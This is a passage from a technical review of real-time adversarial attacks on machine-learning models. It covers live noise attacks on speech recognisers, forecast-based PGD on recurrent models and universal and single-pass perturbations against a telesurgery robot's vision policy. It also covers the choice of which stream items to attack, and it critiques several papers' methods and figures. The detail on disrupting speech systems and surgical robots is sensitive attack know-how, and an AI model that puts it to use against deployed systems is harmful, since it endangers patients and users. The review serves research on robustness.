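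A correct gradient may still come too late. PGD can change any coordinate on every pass, while a live attacker gets only one chance to change each. The attacker still has a gradient, and missing some coordinates only reduces the gain, as a mask does.

A live attacker also finds out whether the noise worked only after the last point, while an offline attacker can check the model's answer after every step and start again if necessary. This makes learning by trial and error hard too, because a single result at the end doesn't show which of many earlier actions helped.

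Attackers lack feedback only when the model answers once. Joe, Shin and Hamm (2022), in *Online Evasion Attacks on Recurrent Models*, point out that a self-driving system has to choose a steering angle continuously. An attacker on such a system may see the effect of a perturbation almost at once, but each perturbation can also affect all later outputs.

The published forms of FGSM and PGD don't fit the rule for live attacks, but an attacker who can model how the stream will continue may still be able to use derivatives. Chen and Zhu (2019) planned attacks on time-series forecasts this way, one step at a time, in *Optimal Attack against Autoregressive Models by Manipulating the Environment*. Their white-box attacker knew how the data would evolve, apart from random noise. The paper first appeared in February 2019, three months before Gong and colleagues described theirs as, to the best of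 their knowledge, the first study of dynamic real-time attacks.

### Copying an attacker who has heard everything

Gong and colleagues avoid computing anything difficult during the attack. They train a neural network in advance to imitate an offline attacker, which they call the expert:

1. Run the expert on each recording in a training set and save the perturbation it finds.
2. For each moment in a recording, pair the audio up to that moment with the expert's perturbation d + 1 points later.
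3. Train a recurrent network, which reads a sequence piece by piece and keeps a running summary of it, to predict the perturbation from the audio so far.
4. During the attack, feed the network each new piece of audio and play the noise that it predicts.

This makes the attack fast, because the trained network needs only one forward pass for each update. By contrast, Gong and colleagues mention an offline attack on speech that takes about an hour per recording. Learning from the expert's worked examples also deals with the missing feedback, because the network doesn't have to learn from its own successes and failures.

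The weakness is that the expert's choices depend on audio that the network hasn't received. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem in robots and other agents that learn from a better-informed teacher, and proves that the student learns the average of what the teacher would do in all the situations that look the same to the student.

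That average can be a bad choice. In one of the paper's examples, a student faces four doors. The first has a prize of 1 behind it and opens with a fixed code that the student could learn by trial and error. Of the other three, one hides a prize of 2 and two hide a penalty of 2, and only the teacher knows which is which. The teacher always opens the door with the prize of 2, so the student learns to pick one of those three doors at random and loses 0.67 on average. The student never learns the safe door because the teacher never needs it. A live attacker could have the same problem if the best option is a cautious perturbation that works fairly well whatever comes next, since an expert who has heard the whole recording would have no reason to use it.

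The same thing can happen with a single slope. Suppose that, given what the attacker has heard, a slope is 1 with probability 75% and −1 otherwise. The best live choice is +ε, which gains 0.5ε on average. An FGSM expert would use +ε three times out of four and −ε the rest of the time. A network trained to imitate the expert by minimizing the squared error learns the average, +0.5ε. It gains only 0.25ε on average, half as much as the best live choice, even though it has learned its task perfectly.

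It can also reverse the direction. If the slope is 5 with a probability of 25% and −1 otherwise, its average is 0.5, so the attacker should push upwards. But the expert's signs leave out the size of the slope. The expert pushes downwards three times out of four, so the network learns to push by −0.5ε, which lowers the model's loss on average.

According to *RAIL* (2026), a paper on training robots by imitation, the problem disappears if the teacher's extra information has no effect on its actions once the student's observation is known. An offline attacker will rarely meet that condition, because its effectiveness comes from using the whole recording.

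### The test on spoken commands

Gong and colleagues tested their method on a neural network that recognizes ten spoken words, including "yes", "left" and "stop". Most of the recordings were exactly one second long, and the model classified 88.7% of the validation recordings correctly.

The attacker could play five equally loud bursts of noise, each lasting 0.01 seconds, and chose only when to play them. They didn't know the model's weights but could query it as often as they liked and see its confidence in each answer.

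The expert used differential evolution, the search method from the one-pixel attack, to choose burst times instead of pixels. It kept 10 candidate sets of times and improved them over 75 rounds, using roughly 750 queries per recording. Gong and colleagues ran it on more than 20,000 recordings to train the live network.

Every 0.01 seconds during an attack, the live network re-estimated the five best times to play a burst. If one of those times had arrived or already passed, the attacker played the burst immediately.

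At full volume, the live attack changed the model's answer on up to 43.5% of recordings, compared with 90.5% for the best offline expert. At most volumes, the live attack succeeded 30% to 50% as often as the expert, and it clearly outperformed random noise. The 43.5% comes from recordings the speech model had seen in training. On recordings new to both the speech model and the attack network, the live attack succeeded up to 42.2% of the time. The experiment did not include the way a real room weakens and distorts sound. The noise was audible, though it sounded like ordinary loudspeaker interference.

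The network's estimates did depend on the audio it received. Before any speech arrived, they were similar for every recording. They hardly moved during silence but changed a lot once the person began to speak. In one recording, they settled only after half of the speech had passed, when the attacker had already played three of the five bursts.

### What the gap measures

The difference between 90.5% and 43.5% cannot be attributed to missing future audio alone, because the live attacker also used a different method. The expert searched for good times to attack by querying the model hundreds of times about each recording, while the live network had to predict the result of that search without any queries.

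Gong and colleagues' error analysis suggests that prediction was the larger problem. During live attacks, the network's times differed from the expert's by 0.1135 seconds on average. When the network received the whole recording before giving its estimate, the average error was still 0.1091 seconds, which is only about 4% lower and about eleven times the length of a burst.

For comparison, if the expert's five times were spread at random over the second, always guessing the same five typical times would give an average error of about 0.13 seconds. The expert's times probably weren't spread so evenly, but the comparison suggests that the network had learned only a modest part of the expert's timing, even with the whole recording available.

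One reason is that the expert's search is random and can give different times for the same recording. If it sometimes returns 0.2 seconds and sometimes 0.8, a network trained on squared error will tend towards 0.5, which may be a poor time to play the burst. Gong and colleagues note that a deterministic expert would be easier to copy. They limited the size of the search to keep the computation manageable, so some of this randomness remained.

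The timing figures don't show how much of the 47-point gap in success comes from imitation, because a burst can miss the expert's time and still work, or miss it slightly and fail. A direct test would add the bursts to each recording offline, at the times the network chose after hearing all of it, and count how many answers changed. If the success rate were still close to 43.5%, missing observation would have reduced the attacker's success very little. Gong and colleagues don't report this test.

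The expert's 90.5% is also a demanding standard. *Lookahead-Bounded Q-Learning* (2020), a paper on learning to make decisions over time, notes that the best result with knowledge of the future is an upper bound on what anyone can achieve without it, and that this bound can be quite loose. Even a perfect live attacker might therefore fall well short of an offline one. Measuring how much an attacker loses by not seeing future input would require comparing the offline attack with the best possible live attack, and the imitation network was probably much weaker than that.

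The experiment also can't show how much a gradient attack loses, because neither the expert nor the live network used the speech model's gradients. The speech model first converted the sound into frequency features, and Gong and colleagues considered it hard to compute gradients through that step.

Better evidence comes from Joe and colleagues, who rebuilt the imitation attack and compared it with one that runs PGD on predicted future data. Both attacks aimed to change the model's last answer, as in the original paper. The imitation attack achieved between 24% and 94% of the expert's performance, and the attack using predictions achieved between 88% and 100%. The attacker could see and change the current item, a looser rule than the one for live speech. Neither attack could see future data, so missing data alone can't explain why imitation did worse. Imitation's main advantage was speed,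 since the other attack had to run PGD while the data was arriving.

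## Can a forecast replace the part of the input the attacker cannot see?

An attacker can run PGD on a live stream by forecasting the values that haven't arrived yet. They generate several plausible continuations of the stream, compute a gradient for each and average the gradients, as with the sample prompts earlier. This average estimates E[g | o], the expected gradient given what the attacker has seen.

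The attacker should sample realistic continuations rather than use their average. Suppose the slope along the current coordinate is x² − 0.5, where x is the next value in the stream and is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The slope is 0.5 for both values, so an attacker who uses either one will push upwards, which is correct. But a forecaster that minimizes squared error predicts their average, x = 0, where the slope is −0.5, so an attacker who relies on this forecast will always push the wrong way.

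### Running PGD on an imagined future

Joe and colleagues used a forecast in place of the unseen input to attack recurrent models that give an answer after every item in a stream. Such a model keeps a running summary of the stream, called its hidden state, h. Perturbing the current item changes h, which affects later answers.

The attacker has a target answer for each step, and the loss measures how far the model's answer is from that target, so here the attacker wants the loss to be low. At time t, the total still to come is

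Lₜ(xₜ + δₜ, hₜ) + [ Lₜ₊₁(xₜ₊₁ + δₜ₊₁, hₜ₊₁) + Lₜ₊₂(xₜ₊₂ + δₜ₊₂, hₜ₊₂) + … ].

The attacker can compute the first term exactly. The terms in brackets depend on δₜ through the hidden states, but they also depend on inputs that haven't arrived yet.

A greedy attack ignores the brackets, and this can backfire. Suppose raising the current item lowers the current loss at a rate of 1 but raises the next loss at a rate of 3. The greedy attacker raises the item by ε and ends up 2ε worse off. An attacker who looks one step ahead would lower it by ε instead and gain 2ε. The clairvoyant attack, at the other extreme, uses the real future. Nobody could carry it out, but it shows how much an attacker could gain by knowing what comes next.

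Joe and colleagues' predictive attack replaces the real future with generated data:

1. In advance, train a second network on example streams to generate a plausible next item from the items so far.
2. At time t, use it to generate several versions of the next K items.
3. Run PGD on the current perturbation and the next K perturbations together, to lower the total loss averaged over those versions.
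4. Add δₜ to the current item, and repeat from step 2 when the next item arrives.

They tested this on six datasets. Two were images that the model received one column at a time. The others were hospital records for predicting a patient's death, motion readings for identifying a person, camera frames for steering, and weather readings for predicting a building's electricity use. In the four classification tasks, they counted how often the model gave the label the attacker wanted.

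At the largest budgets tested, the predictive attack achieved on average 98% of the clairvoyant attack's success rate and 138% of the greedy attack's. Joe and colleagues also tried a version that filled in the future with random items from past data instead of forecasting it, and this did 93% as well as the predictive attack. If the clairvoyant attack scores 100, the predictive attack scores roughly 98, the random-data version 91 and the greedy attack 71. Most of the benefit of looking ahead therefore came from taking the model's memory into account, which an attacker can do with almost any stand-in for the future, and less came from realistic forecasts.

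Another test used smaller budgets and mixed 40% random noise into the forecasts. The table shows how often the model gave the attacker's chosen label.

| Task | Greedy | Noisy forecast | Normal forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 56% | 64% | 66% |
| Pictures of clothing | 63% | 74% | 76% |
| Patient mortality | 52% | 80% | 85% |
| Identifying a person by movement | 28% | 25% | 34% |

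In the first three tasks, a poor forecast worked nearly as well as a normal one. In the movement task, a poor forecast was slightly worse than none. Forecasting too far ahead also weakened the attack, probably because the forecasts became less accurate.

The 98% figure comes from favorable conditions, including an attacker who can see each item before changing it. Someone who has tampered with a sensor can realistically do this by intercepting each reading, but someone adding noise to sound in a room cannot. Large budgets may also hide differences between attacks, since strong attacks all come close to the maximum.

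The attack was also too slow for the steering task. It needed 0.25 seconds per frame to reach 90% of its full effect, but a new frame arrives about every 0.03 seconds. Hospital records and electricity readings arrive so rarely that speed didn't matter.

### Forecasting the perturbation instead

A second of speech contains at least 16,000 samples, and a sentence can continue in many ways. Chiquier and colleagues considered it infeasible to generate future speech for an attack, so they trained a network to predict the perturbation directly. The "attacker" here is the speaker, or someone on their side, trying to prevent eavesdropping by speech recognition software. The network takes the last two seconds of speech and produces half a second of quiet noise, which is played half a second later.

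To train the noise network, they added its noise to what the person in a recording actually said next, passed the result to the speech model, and used backpropagation to adjust the network so that the speech model's loss went up. The gradients are the same ones PGD uses, but computed in advance on recordings whose future is known. Each recording shows only one continuation, but over many recordings the network learns noise that works well on average for whatever tends to follow.

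Training the network on the loss itself avoids a weakness of Gong and colleagues' imitation method. In the earlier example where imitation reversed the direction of the push, the network would learn the right direction because this training accounts for the size of each slope.

Chiquier and colleagues measured the word error rate, which is the number of words the speech model gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. It can exceed 100% if the model adds enough words. The table shows the results for DeepSpeech, an established speech recognition model.

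| Noise | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 11.3% |
| White noise with the same amplitude limit | 12.8% |
| White noise with 12.5 times the limit | 47.1% |
| PGD computed on past speech and played late | 20.5% |
| Predicted noise | 80.2% |
| Offline PGD | 100.9% |

The late version of PGD computes a perturbation for speech that has already gone by and adds it to the speech that follows. It raised errors only about a tenth as much as offline PGD did, while the predicted noise raised them about three quarters as much. The comparison favored late PGD, because it ignored the three seconds or more that PGD took to process two seconds of speech. However, offline PGD used only 10 steps, so a more thorough offline attack might have outperformed the predicted noise by more.

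Stale gradients worked better against another speech model, Wav2Vec2. Stale PGD raised its error rate from 3.8% to 44.4%, nearly half of the increase that offline PGD achieved. A perturbation made for one moment of speech evidently carried over to the next much better on that model.

The researchers tested whether the predicted noise depended on the speech the network had received by playing noise made for one speaker over the speech of another. The error rate on DeepSpeech fell from 80.2% to 35.0%, so most of the effect depended on that speech. But this comparison overstates the advantage over a blind attack, because a perturbation designed to work on all speakers would probably do better than noise made for a different speaker. Swapping speakers also changes both the voice and the words, so the test can't show whether the network had predicted the words or had mainly adapted to the voice.

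The effect of delay gives some evidence that the network anticipated part of the speech. The network in the delay test described earlier hadn't trained for the longer delays, but when Chiquier and colleagues trained a separate network for each delay, the error rate still fell as the delay grew. Some of that fall may be because a longer delay leaves more of the beginning of the speech without noise.

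*VSMask* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) used the same approach against voice cloning, where a program imitates a person from a recording of their speech. The noise makes the clone sound like someone else. The network takes in 1.25 seconds of speech, then predicts 0.4 seconds of noise at a time, to be played 0.4 seconds later. It can't produce noise for the first 1.65 seconds, so a universal perturbation covers that part.

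When one man's speech was used to imitate another man, 91.9% of the clones made from unprotected recordings passed an automatic voice check. With a short universal perturbation repeated throughout, 11.0% passed. None passed with VSMask or offline PGD, although 1,500 steps of PGD made the clones slightly less similar to the real speaker than VSMask did. Forecasting may lose so little here because a person's voice changes much less from second to second than their words do.

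### Guessing the words to come

Xie and colleagues sort attacks on speech by what the attacker knows. With perfect information, the attacker has the whole recording, as offline PGD requires. With hidden information, they have none of it and must use a universal perturbation. With partial information, they hear the beginning and must act on that. Xie and colleagues point out that the attacker can still draw inferences from what they hear. An attacker can therefore use a language model to predict how the sentence will continue.

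Their attack, Semantic Gambit, transcribes the opening of the recording with the target model, a large version of Wav2Vec 2.0. The language model Llama 3 8B then predicts the next few words, and a third network turns the audio, the transcript and the prediction into three seconds of noise. They trained this network much as Chiquier and colleagues trained theirs, using the speech model's gradients on recordings. The noise is 20 decibels quieter than the speech, or about a tenth of its amplitude.

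The guess is computed from the opening o, so it adds no information about what this particular speaker will say next, and E[g | o] stays the same when the attacker adds the guess to o. An ideal attacker who already knew how English sentences continue would gain nothing from it. But a small noise network trained on 100 hours of speech won't have learned those patterns well, and a language model can supply some of them.

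Xie and colleagues tested openings of one, two, three and four seconds, with three different delays before the noise began. The table gives the average word error rate over the four openings. Without an attack, the rate was about 2%.

| Attack | No delay | 0.5 s delay | 1 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal perturbation | 13.8% | 13.9% | 12.2% |
| Audio of the opening only | 15.6% | 17.1% | 14.2% |
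| Audio, transcript and guessed words | 27.9% | 19.2% | 17.0% |
| Audio, transcript and true coming words | 17.9% | 16.2% | 18.1% |
| Offline PGD | 14.2% | 13.6% | 12.8% |

The delay doesn't restrict offline PGD or the universal perturbation. Their results still vary because the delay changes which three seconds the noise covers and which recordings are long enough to include.

The highest error rate, 35.6%, came from the attack with text after a one-second opening with no delay. Without text, the attack reached 15.2% in the same setting. With a delay, text added only two or three percentage points on average, and in some settings it didn't help. After a one-second opening and a half-second delay, the error rate was 16.3% with text and 19.6% without. After a three-second opening and a one-second delay, it was 11.3% with text and 11.1% without.

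The hardware Xie and colleagues used could achieve only the one-second delay. The whole calculation took 0.66 seconds on average, nearly all of it spent on the language model. The 35.6% therefore comes from a simulation in which this step took no time.

The smaller benefit at a one-second delay may still be real. Xie and colleagues also trained three other designs of the noise network with the same text, and these averaged between 16.9% and 18.3%, compared with 14.2% for audio alone. But results for individual settings varied widely, with the four designs ranging from 14.7% to 28.3% for a two-second opening and a one-second delay. The published confidence intervals account for the choice of test recordings but not for variation between training runs, so differences of a few points in a single setting mean little.

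These error rates are also hard to compare with Chiquier and colleagues', because the noise lasts only three seconds and many of the words in a recording fall outside it.

### Why did offline PGD do worse?

Semantic Gambit beat offline PGD at every opening length when there was no delay. Xie and colleagues conclude that knowledge of language makes up for not hearing what comes next.

An attacker who has the whole recording can ignore the ending, run Semantic Gambit on the opening, and add exactly the same noise. The best attack that uses the whole recording must therefore reach at least the 35.6% that Semantic Gambit reached in the same setting. PGD reached only 17.0% there, so it missed a much better perturbation within the same budget. Xie and colleagues' own results show that this version of PGD was not the upper bound for gradient attacks that they describe.

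*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes a similar warning sign in tests of defences. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so if black-box attacks work better, something is probably wrong with the gradient search. The same reasoning applies to attackers who differ in how much of the input they see.

PGD had the same limit of 20 decibels, so the budget doesn't explain the failure. It took 40 steps, each a fifth as long as the largest allowed perturbation, so it could easily have reached that limit. The search may have needed more steps or smaller ones. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking whether an attack improves with twice as many steps, different step sizes or a random starting point, but Xie and colleagues report none of these checks. PGD may also have raised the loss further than the other attacks did, but by making the model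 very wrong about a few words instead of slightly wrong about many.

Other researchers have obtained much higher error rates with PGD. In *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, Olivier and Raj (2022) ran 100 steps on a smaller version of Wav2Vec 2.0 and then tried the perturbations on a large version. The large version's error rate rose to 45.9%, even though the noise came from a different model and was 5 decibels quieter than in Xie and colleagues' tests. Olivier and Raj could alter the whole recording, which explains part of the difference, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the argument about copying.

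An attacker could beat this version of PGD without text. The audio-only attack beat it in 8 of the 12 settings, and the universal perturbation, which uses nothing from the recording, beat it in 3.

Xie and colleagues' comparison with earlier live attacks has a similar problem. They report that Semantic Gambit causes about three times as many errors as their reconstruction of Chiquier and colleagues' method. But this reconstruction did worse than the universal perturbation in all 12 settings. A network that receives the opening could ignore it and play the universal perturbation every time, so the reconstruction can't have been close to the best an audio-only attack can do.

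### Does the guess have to be right?

If the text helps by revealing which words are coming, the correct words should help more than a guess. Xie and colleagues tested this by training a version of the attack that received the speech model's own transcript of the next three seconds. It did worse than the version with guessed words in 9 of the 12 settings. It did better only at a one-second delay, for three of the four openings.

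Forecast accuracy therefore doesn't explain the gain. An attacker who has the true words could also ask a language model for a guess, so having the true words can't really be a disadvantage. The worse results with the true words probably come from how well each network happened to train. Xie and colleagues conclude that the attack benefits from having text, even if the text doesn't match what the person goes on to say.

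Their experiments don't show whether the guess helps. The audio-only version lacked both the guess and the transcript of the opening, so the whole benefit could come from the transcript. A version with the transcript but not the guess would show how much the guess adds. Replacing the guess with an unrelated sentence would also be informative, as replacing forecasts with random past data was for Joe and colleagues.

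### The failure on Whisper

The noise had almost no effect on Whisper, a speech model from OpenAI with a different design. Xie and colleagues tried four attacks on the small version of Whisper, including the universal perturbation and the version with the true words. The error rate stayed between 4.1% and 5.3%, compared with about 4% without an attack. They suggest that Whisper can use the surrounding words to correct a damaged passage, and that it processes sound too differently for the same noise to work.

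But they had computed all of the noise on other models, so the result shows that the noise doesn't transfer to Whisper, not that Whisper resists gradient attacks. In *There is more than one kind of robustness* (2022), Olivier and Raj ran 200 steps of PGD on Whisper itself, using the complete recording and noise less than a fifth as strong relative to the speech. Error rates rose to between 45% and 103% across nine versions, including 67% and 75% for the two small ones.

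A live attack on Whisper would need a noise network trained with Whisper's own gradients, which Xie and colleagues didn't try. We can therefore learn little from their results about how much weaker an attack on Whisper becomes when the attacker can't hear upcoming audio.

### Gradients without the real future

All of these attacks use gradients. Joe and colleagues compute them during the attack, on generated data. The speech attacks compute them beforehand, on recordings, to train a network that can respond quickly to live sound. With a live stream, the attacker cannot compute the gradient at the real input, but gradients from similar inputs can still be useful.

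How similar those inputs have to be depends on the model and the task. Random past data was enough for most of the effect on Joe and colleagues' recurrent models, where how the models carried a perturbation forward mattered more than the exact future values. But on DeepSpeech, perturbations computed for the previous few seconds of the same person's speech were nearly useless, and the attacker needed a network trained to deal with what usually comes next.

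Some live attacks work without forecasting or hearing any of the speech. *GhostPrefix* (Liu, Innuganti and Yan, 2026) used gradients to design a sound of about one second that an attacker plays just before someone starts talking. In digital tests on 13 speech models, these sounds made the model write the attacker's chosen sentence 93.4% of the time on average, whatever the person went on to say. Because the sound comes before the speech, it doesn't have to be quiet relative to it, so the attacker has more freedom than in the other studies.

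## What if the attacker has little time and few chances to act?

Someone who has tampered with the link between a camera and a robot can see each frame in full and change any pixel before passing it on. This attacker can run the PGD loop as written, but the next frame arrives a fraction of a second later, so there may not be time to finish the computation. Each altered frame also gives someone another chance to notice the attack, so the attacker may be able to risk altering only a few.

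### Fitting the computation between two inputs

Each PGD step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. If the two passes together take 5 milliseconds and a new frame arrives every 40, the attacker can take at most eight steps per frame. If a larger model needs 50 milliseconds for both passes, even FGSM, which takes only one step, can't finish before the next frame arrives.

The simplest solution is to do all the computation in advance. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey, reports that a universal perturbation requires tens to thousands of passes beforehand and none during the attack. It also describes CopyCAT, which stores one perturbation for each action an agent could take. The attacker chooses which wrong action to provoke and looks up the matching perturbation. According to the survey, such attacks need little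 computation but are less effective because they aren't tailored to each input.

In *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Tekgul, Wang and colleagues (2021) used universal perturbations against agents that play Atari games. Their attacks took 0.027 milliseconds during play, compared with about 1.8 milliseconds for earlier ones. At 60 frames per second, a new frame arrives every 16.7 milliseconds, so the earlier attacks would also be fast enough. The attacks that are too slow are the ones that solve a long optimization problem for every input.

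Universal perturbations also helped with timing. The agents chose each action from several recent frames, and by the time an attacker had computed a perturbation for all of them, the agent might already have stored the earlier ones unaltered. One of the attacks avoided this by adding the same pattern to every frame as it arrived.

### Starting from a stored perturbation

An attacker with time for a few steps can compute a perturbation in advance and then adjust it to each input. Guesmi, Khasawneh and colleagues did this in *ROOM* (2022) for attacks that try to make a model mistake one particular class for another, such as a handwritten 3 for an 8. They ran an ordinary attack on a set of example images, compared the resulting perturbations, and kept the one that correlated most strongly with the rest. They then started PGD from this perturbation instead of from zero or a random point.

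The table shows how often the model still classified images correctly after a few steps.

| Data | Steps | Start from zero | Random start | Stored start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2 | 99.5% | 97.1% | 76.3% |
| MNIST | 10 | 84.9% | 47.0% | 13.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 71.7% | 62.1% | 48.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 9.6% | 8.8% | 6.7% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 75.0% | 71.9% | 55.6% |
| ImageNet | 3 | 34.4% | 28.1% | 20.9% |

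When the attack ran for 20 steps on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, accuracy fell to zero from every starting point, so a good starting point helps mainly when the attacker has little time.

However, this comparison overstates the advantage of a stored start. On MNIST, the budget was 0.3 and each step was about 0.03, so two steps from zero could use only a fifth of the budget, while a stored perturbation can use all of it immediately. An attacker who knew they had time for only two steps would take much larger ones.

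Guesmi and colleagues also report that, on an older graphics processor, their attack reached a 60% success rate on CIFAR-10 at 200 frames per second, while ordinary PGD did so at only 1.4. This gap is hard to reconcile with the table's underlying figures, in which ordinary PGD succeeded on 59% of the images after two steps and the stored start on 51% after one. Saving about one step can't make an attack more than 100 times faster, so the two tests must have differed in some other way.

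In a video, an attacker can also start from the perturbation for the previous frame. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this in *CIVA* to attack DreamerV3, an agent that learns to predict how its surroundings will change. They first ran PGD on 600 frames and found the 32 directions, out of 12,288 dimensions, that best summarized the resulting perturbations. During the attack, they took eight steps per frame within those directions.

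In a simulated walking task, a perturbation tailored to each frame reduced the agent's score from 952 to 704. A fixed universal perturbation did nearly as well, reducing it to 731, while PGD on all the pixels reduced it only to 832. Tailoring mattered much more in Pong, where the tailored perturbation reduced the score from 21 to 3 and the fixed one reduced it only to 18. Each score is an average over only five episodes.

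The attack took about a tenth as long per frame as PGD on all the pixels. The CIVA paper attributes this to adjusting 32 numbers instead of 12,288, but each step still computes the gradient for every pixel before projecting it onto the 32 directions. The backward pass therefore takes no less computation, so the explanation is doubtful.

### A test on a surgical robot

*Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared precomputed and live attacks on a physical robot. The robot either moved a piece of foam representing damaged tissue or pushed a needle through artificial skin. One of three learned policies (ACT, Diffusion Policy and π0) controlled it using camera images and its joint positions. The attacker knew the policy's weights and could alter the video before it reached the policy.

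Besides a universal perturbation and PGD, they tested a small network that produces a new perturbation for each image in one forward pass, much like the networks in the speech attacks described earlier. The table shows the robot's success rates with ACT, Diffusion Policy and π0, in that order, when the attacker only wanted to disrupt the task. Each rate comes from 10 attempts.

| Attack | Time per image | Moving tissue | Suturing |
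|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90%, 90%, 70% | 60%, 70%, 50% |
| Random noise | 0.1 ms | 90%, 80%, 60% | 50%, 70%, 50% |
| Universal perturbation | 0.1 ms | 60%, 50%, 0% | 10%, 30%, 20% |
| PGD for each image | 84–4,841 ms | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Single-pass network | 4–18 ms | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 0%, 0% |

The universal perturbation cut the average success rate across the six combinations of task and policy from 72% to 28%, with almost no computation during the operation. PGD cut the rate to zero but took three to five seconds per image against the two slower policies. Unlike PGD, the single-pass network would keep up with 30 frames per second, a common rate for video.

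PGD's delay was also visible. In an informal test, nine students watched recordings of the attacks and pressed a key when something looked wrong. On average, they noticed PGD after 1.8 seconds, because it slowed the video, the single-pass network after 5.2 seconds, and the universal perturbation after 6.3 seconds. The delay itself might also make a robot fail, because the robot would be acting on late images, but the experiment did not test a delay without a perturbation.

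The single-pass network had a looser budget than the other two attacks. Jin and colleagues trained it to make changes that resemble a shift in lighting, with no fixed limit per pixel. In the tissue task, its images scored between 0.68 and 0.81 for similarity to the originals, where 1 means identical, while PGD's scored 0.96 or 0.97. The results show that a fast attack can work, but they don't show that one pass is as good as many steps with the same budget.

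The looser budget may also explain why the network was better than PGD at steering the robot. When the attacker tried to push one joint in a chosen direction during the tissue task, the network shifted the joint's movement that way by 1.9% to 4.6%. PGD shifted it slightly the opposite way for two of the three policies.

### Choosing one item out of a hundred

An attacker who can alter only a few inputs should choose ones where the alteration will change the model's answer. In the four-weight model, a budget of 0.1 can lower the score by at most 1.0, so an input with a score of 3 isn't worth attacking. But if the inputs arrive one at a time, the attacker doesn't know whether an easier one is still to come.

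*Online Adversarial Attacks* (Mladenovic, Bose and colleagues, 2021) formalizes this problem. A stream contains n items, and the attacker may alter at most k of them. The attacker sees each item in full when it arrives, unlike in an attack on live speech, but must decide then whether to alter it.

The simplest case is the secretary problem, in which an employer interviews candidates one at a time and has to hire or reject each on the spot. Suppose 100 items arrive in random order, the attacker can attack only one, and each item's value as a target becomes clear on arrival. The attacker has the best chance of getting the most valuable item by letting about 37 items pass and then attacking the first one that is more valuable than all of those.

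This rule finds the best item about 37% of the time, compared with 1% for a random choice. If the best item is number 60, for example, the attacker will still have the chance to take it only if the best of the previous 59 was among the first 37. The probability of that is 37/59. Adding up the corresponding probabilities for every position after the 37th, and dividing by 100 because each position is equally likely, gives

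(37/37 + 37/38 + … + 37/99) / 100 ≈ 0.371.

The rule always fails when the best item is among the first 37, since the attacker has let it go.

### Choosing several items

For more than one attack, Mladenovic and colleagues propose an algorithm called Virtual+:

1. Let the first t items pass and keep a list of the k highest values.
2. When a later item beats the lowest value on the list, attack it and put its value in place of the lowest one.
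3. Stop after k attacks.

Suppose k is 2 and the first three values are 5, 8 and 3, so the list is 8 and 5. If the next value is 6, the attacker attacks that item and the list becomes 8 and 6. If a 7 follows, the attacker attacks that item too. An older algorithm, Virtual, would add the 7 to the list without attacking, because the 6 it replaces didn't come from the first three items. Mladenovic and colleagues found this extra condition too cautious and removed it.

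They measure such algorithms by the competitive ratio, which compares the expected total value of the chosen items with the total for the best k items in the whole stream. If the attacker lets a fraction α of a long stream pass, they prove that the ratio for two attacks is at least

α · (3(1 − α) + 2α ln α).

This peaks at 0.427 when α is about 0.38. With the best waiting time for each k, the guarantee is 0.457 for three attacks and 0.4769 for four. These were the best results for algorithms with a single waiting period. Algorithms with many separate thresholds can do better, but the attacker has to solve a large optimization problem to set them.

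The guarantees hold for any set of values, but only if the items arrive in random order, which they often don't in real streams. Neighbouring video frames look alike, for instance, so all the easy targets might pass while the attacker is still waiting.

### When the weaker attack wins

Mladenovic and colleagues tested the algorithm on image classifiers that the attacker could neither inspect nor query. The attacker computed a perturbation for every image using a substitute model, and used the substitute's loss on the altered image to estimate the image's value. The attacker then submitted only k of the altered images to the real target. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, the researchers shuffled the 10,000 test images into 1,000 different orders.

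The table shows how often the target misclassified the submitted images when k was 1,000. The "whole stream" column is the researchers' reference for an attacker who can see the whole stream before choosing.

| Data | Attack | Random choice | Virtual+ | Whole stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FGSM | 45.7% | 82.9% | 83.6% |
| MNIST | PGD | 67.9% | 49.7% | 49.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 59.2% | 85.2% | 86.5% |
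| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 68.6% | 79.5% | 79.9% |
| ImageNet | FGSM | 65.0% | 95.8% | 96.2% |
| ImageNet | PGD | 73.8% | 76.4% | 76.8% |

PGD was the stronger attack when the attacker chose images at random, but FGSM was stronger on all three datasets when the attacker used Virtual+. A low competitive ratio evidently doesn't imply a low success rate, because an image doesn't have to be among the very best targets for the attack to work.

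FGSM does better because its losses better predict which attacks will succeed. PGD often raises the substitute's loss a lot even on images that don't fool the real target. Suppose FGSM would fool the target on 50 of 100 images and gives those 50 the highest losses, while PGD would fool it on 70 but gives all 100 the same loss. An attacker who can submit only ten images would succeed with all ten using FGSM, but with seven on average using PGD. An attacker who had the target's weights wouldn't have this problem, because they could check each altered image before submitting it.

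On MNIST, choosing PGD's highest-loss images was worse than choosing at random. The whole-stream reference also did worse than random choice, although the paper describes it as an upper bound based on the target's true losses. An attacker who knew those losses should do at least as well as random choice, so either the reference actually ranked images by the substitute's losses, or the random results came from a different mix of models.

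Choosing the images also changed which models were easier to attack. Robust training lowered FGSM's success rate on randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images from 59.2% to 32.5%. But on 1,000 images chosen by Virtual+, FGSM succeeded 91.7% of the time against robust models and 85.2% against ordinary ones. Mladenovic and colleagues suggest that fewer attacks work on a robust model, but the successful ones have distinctly higher losses, which makes them easy to pick out. The success rate also counts images that the model would have misclassified anyway. Robust training usually makes such mistakes more common, so some of the chosen images may not have needed an attack.

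The reversal didn't happen on MNIST, where only 2.1% of FGSM attacks on the robust model worked. That is about 210 of the 10,000 images, so even an attacker who chose perfectly could succeed on only about 21% of 1,000 submissions. Virtual+ succeeded on 12.7% of them, but on 68.2% when it made only 10 submissions. Even a model that resists nearly every attack can therefore be vulnerable to an attacker who waits for the few images on which the attack is likely to work.

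### Waiting for the right moment

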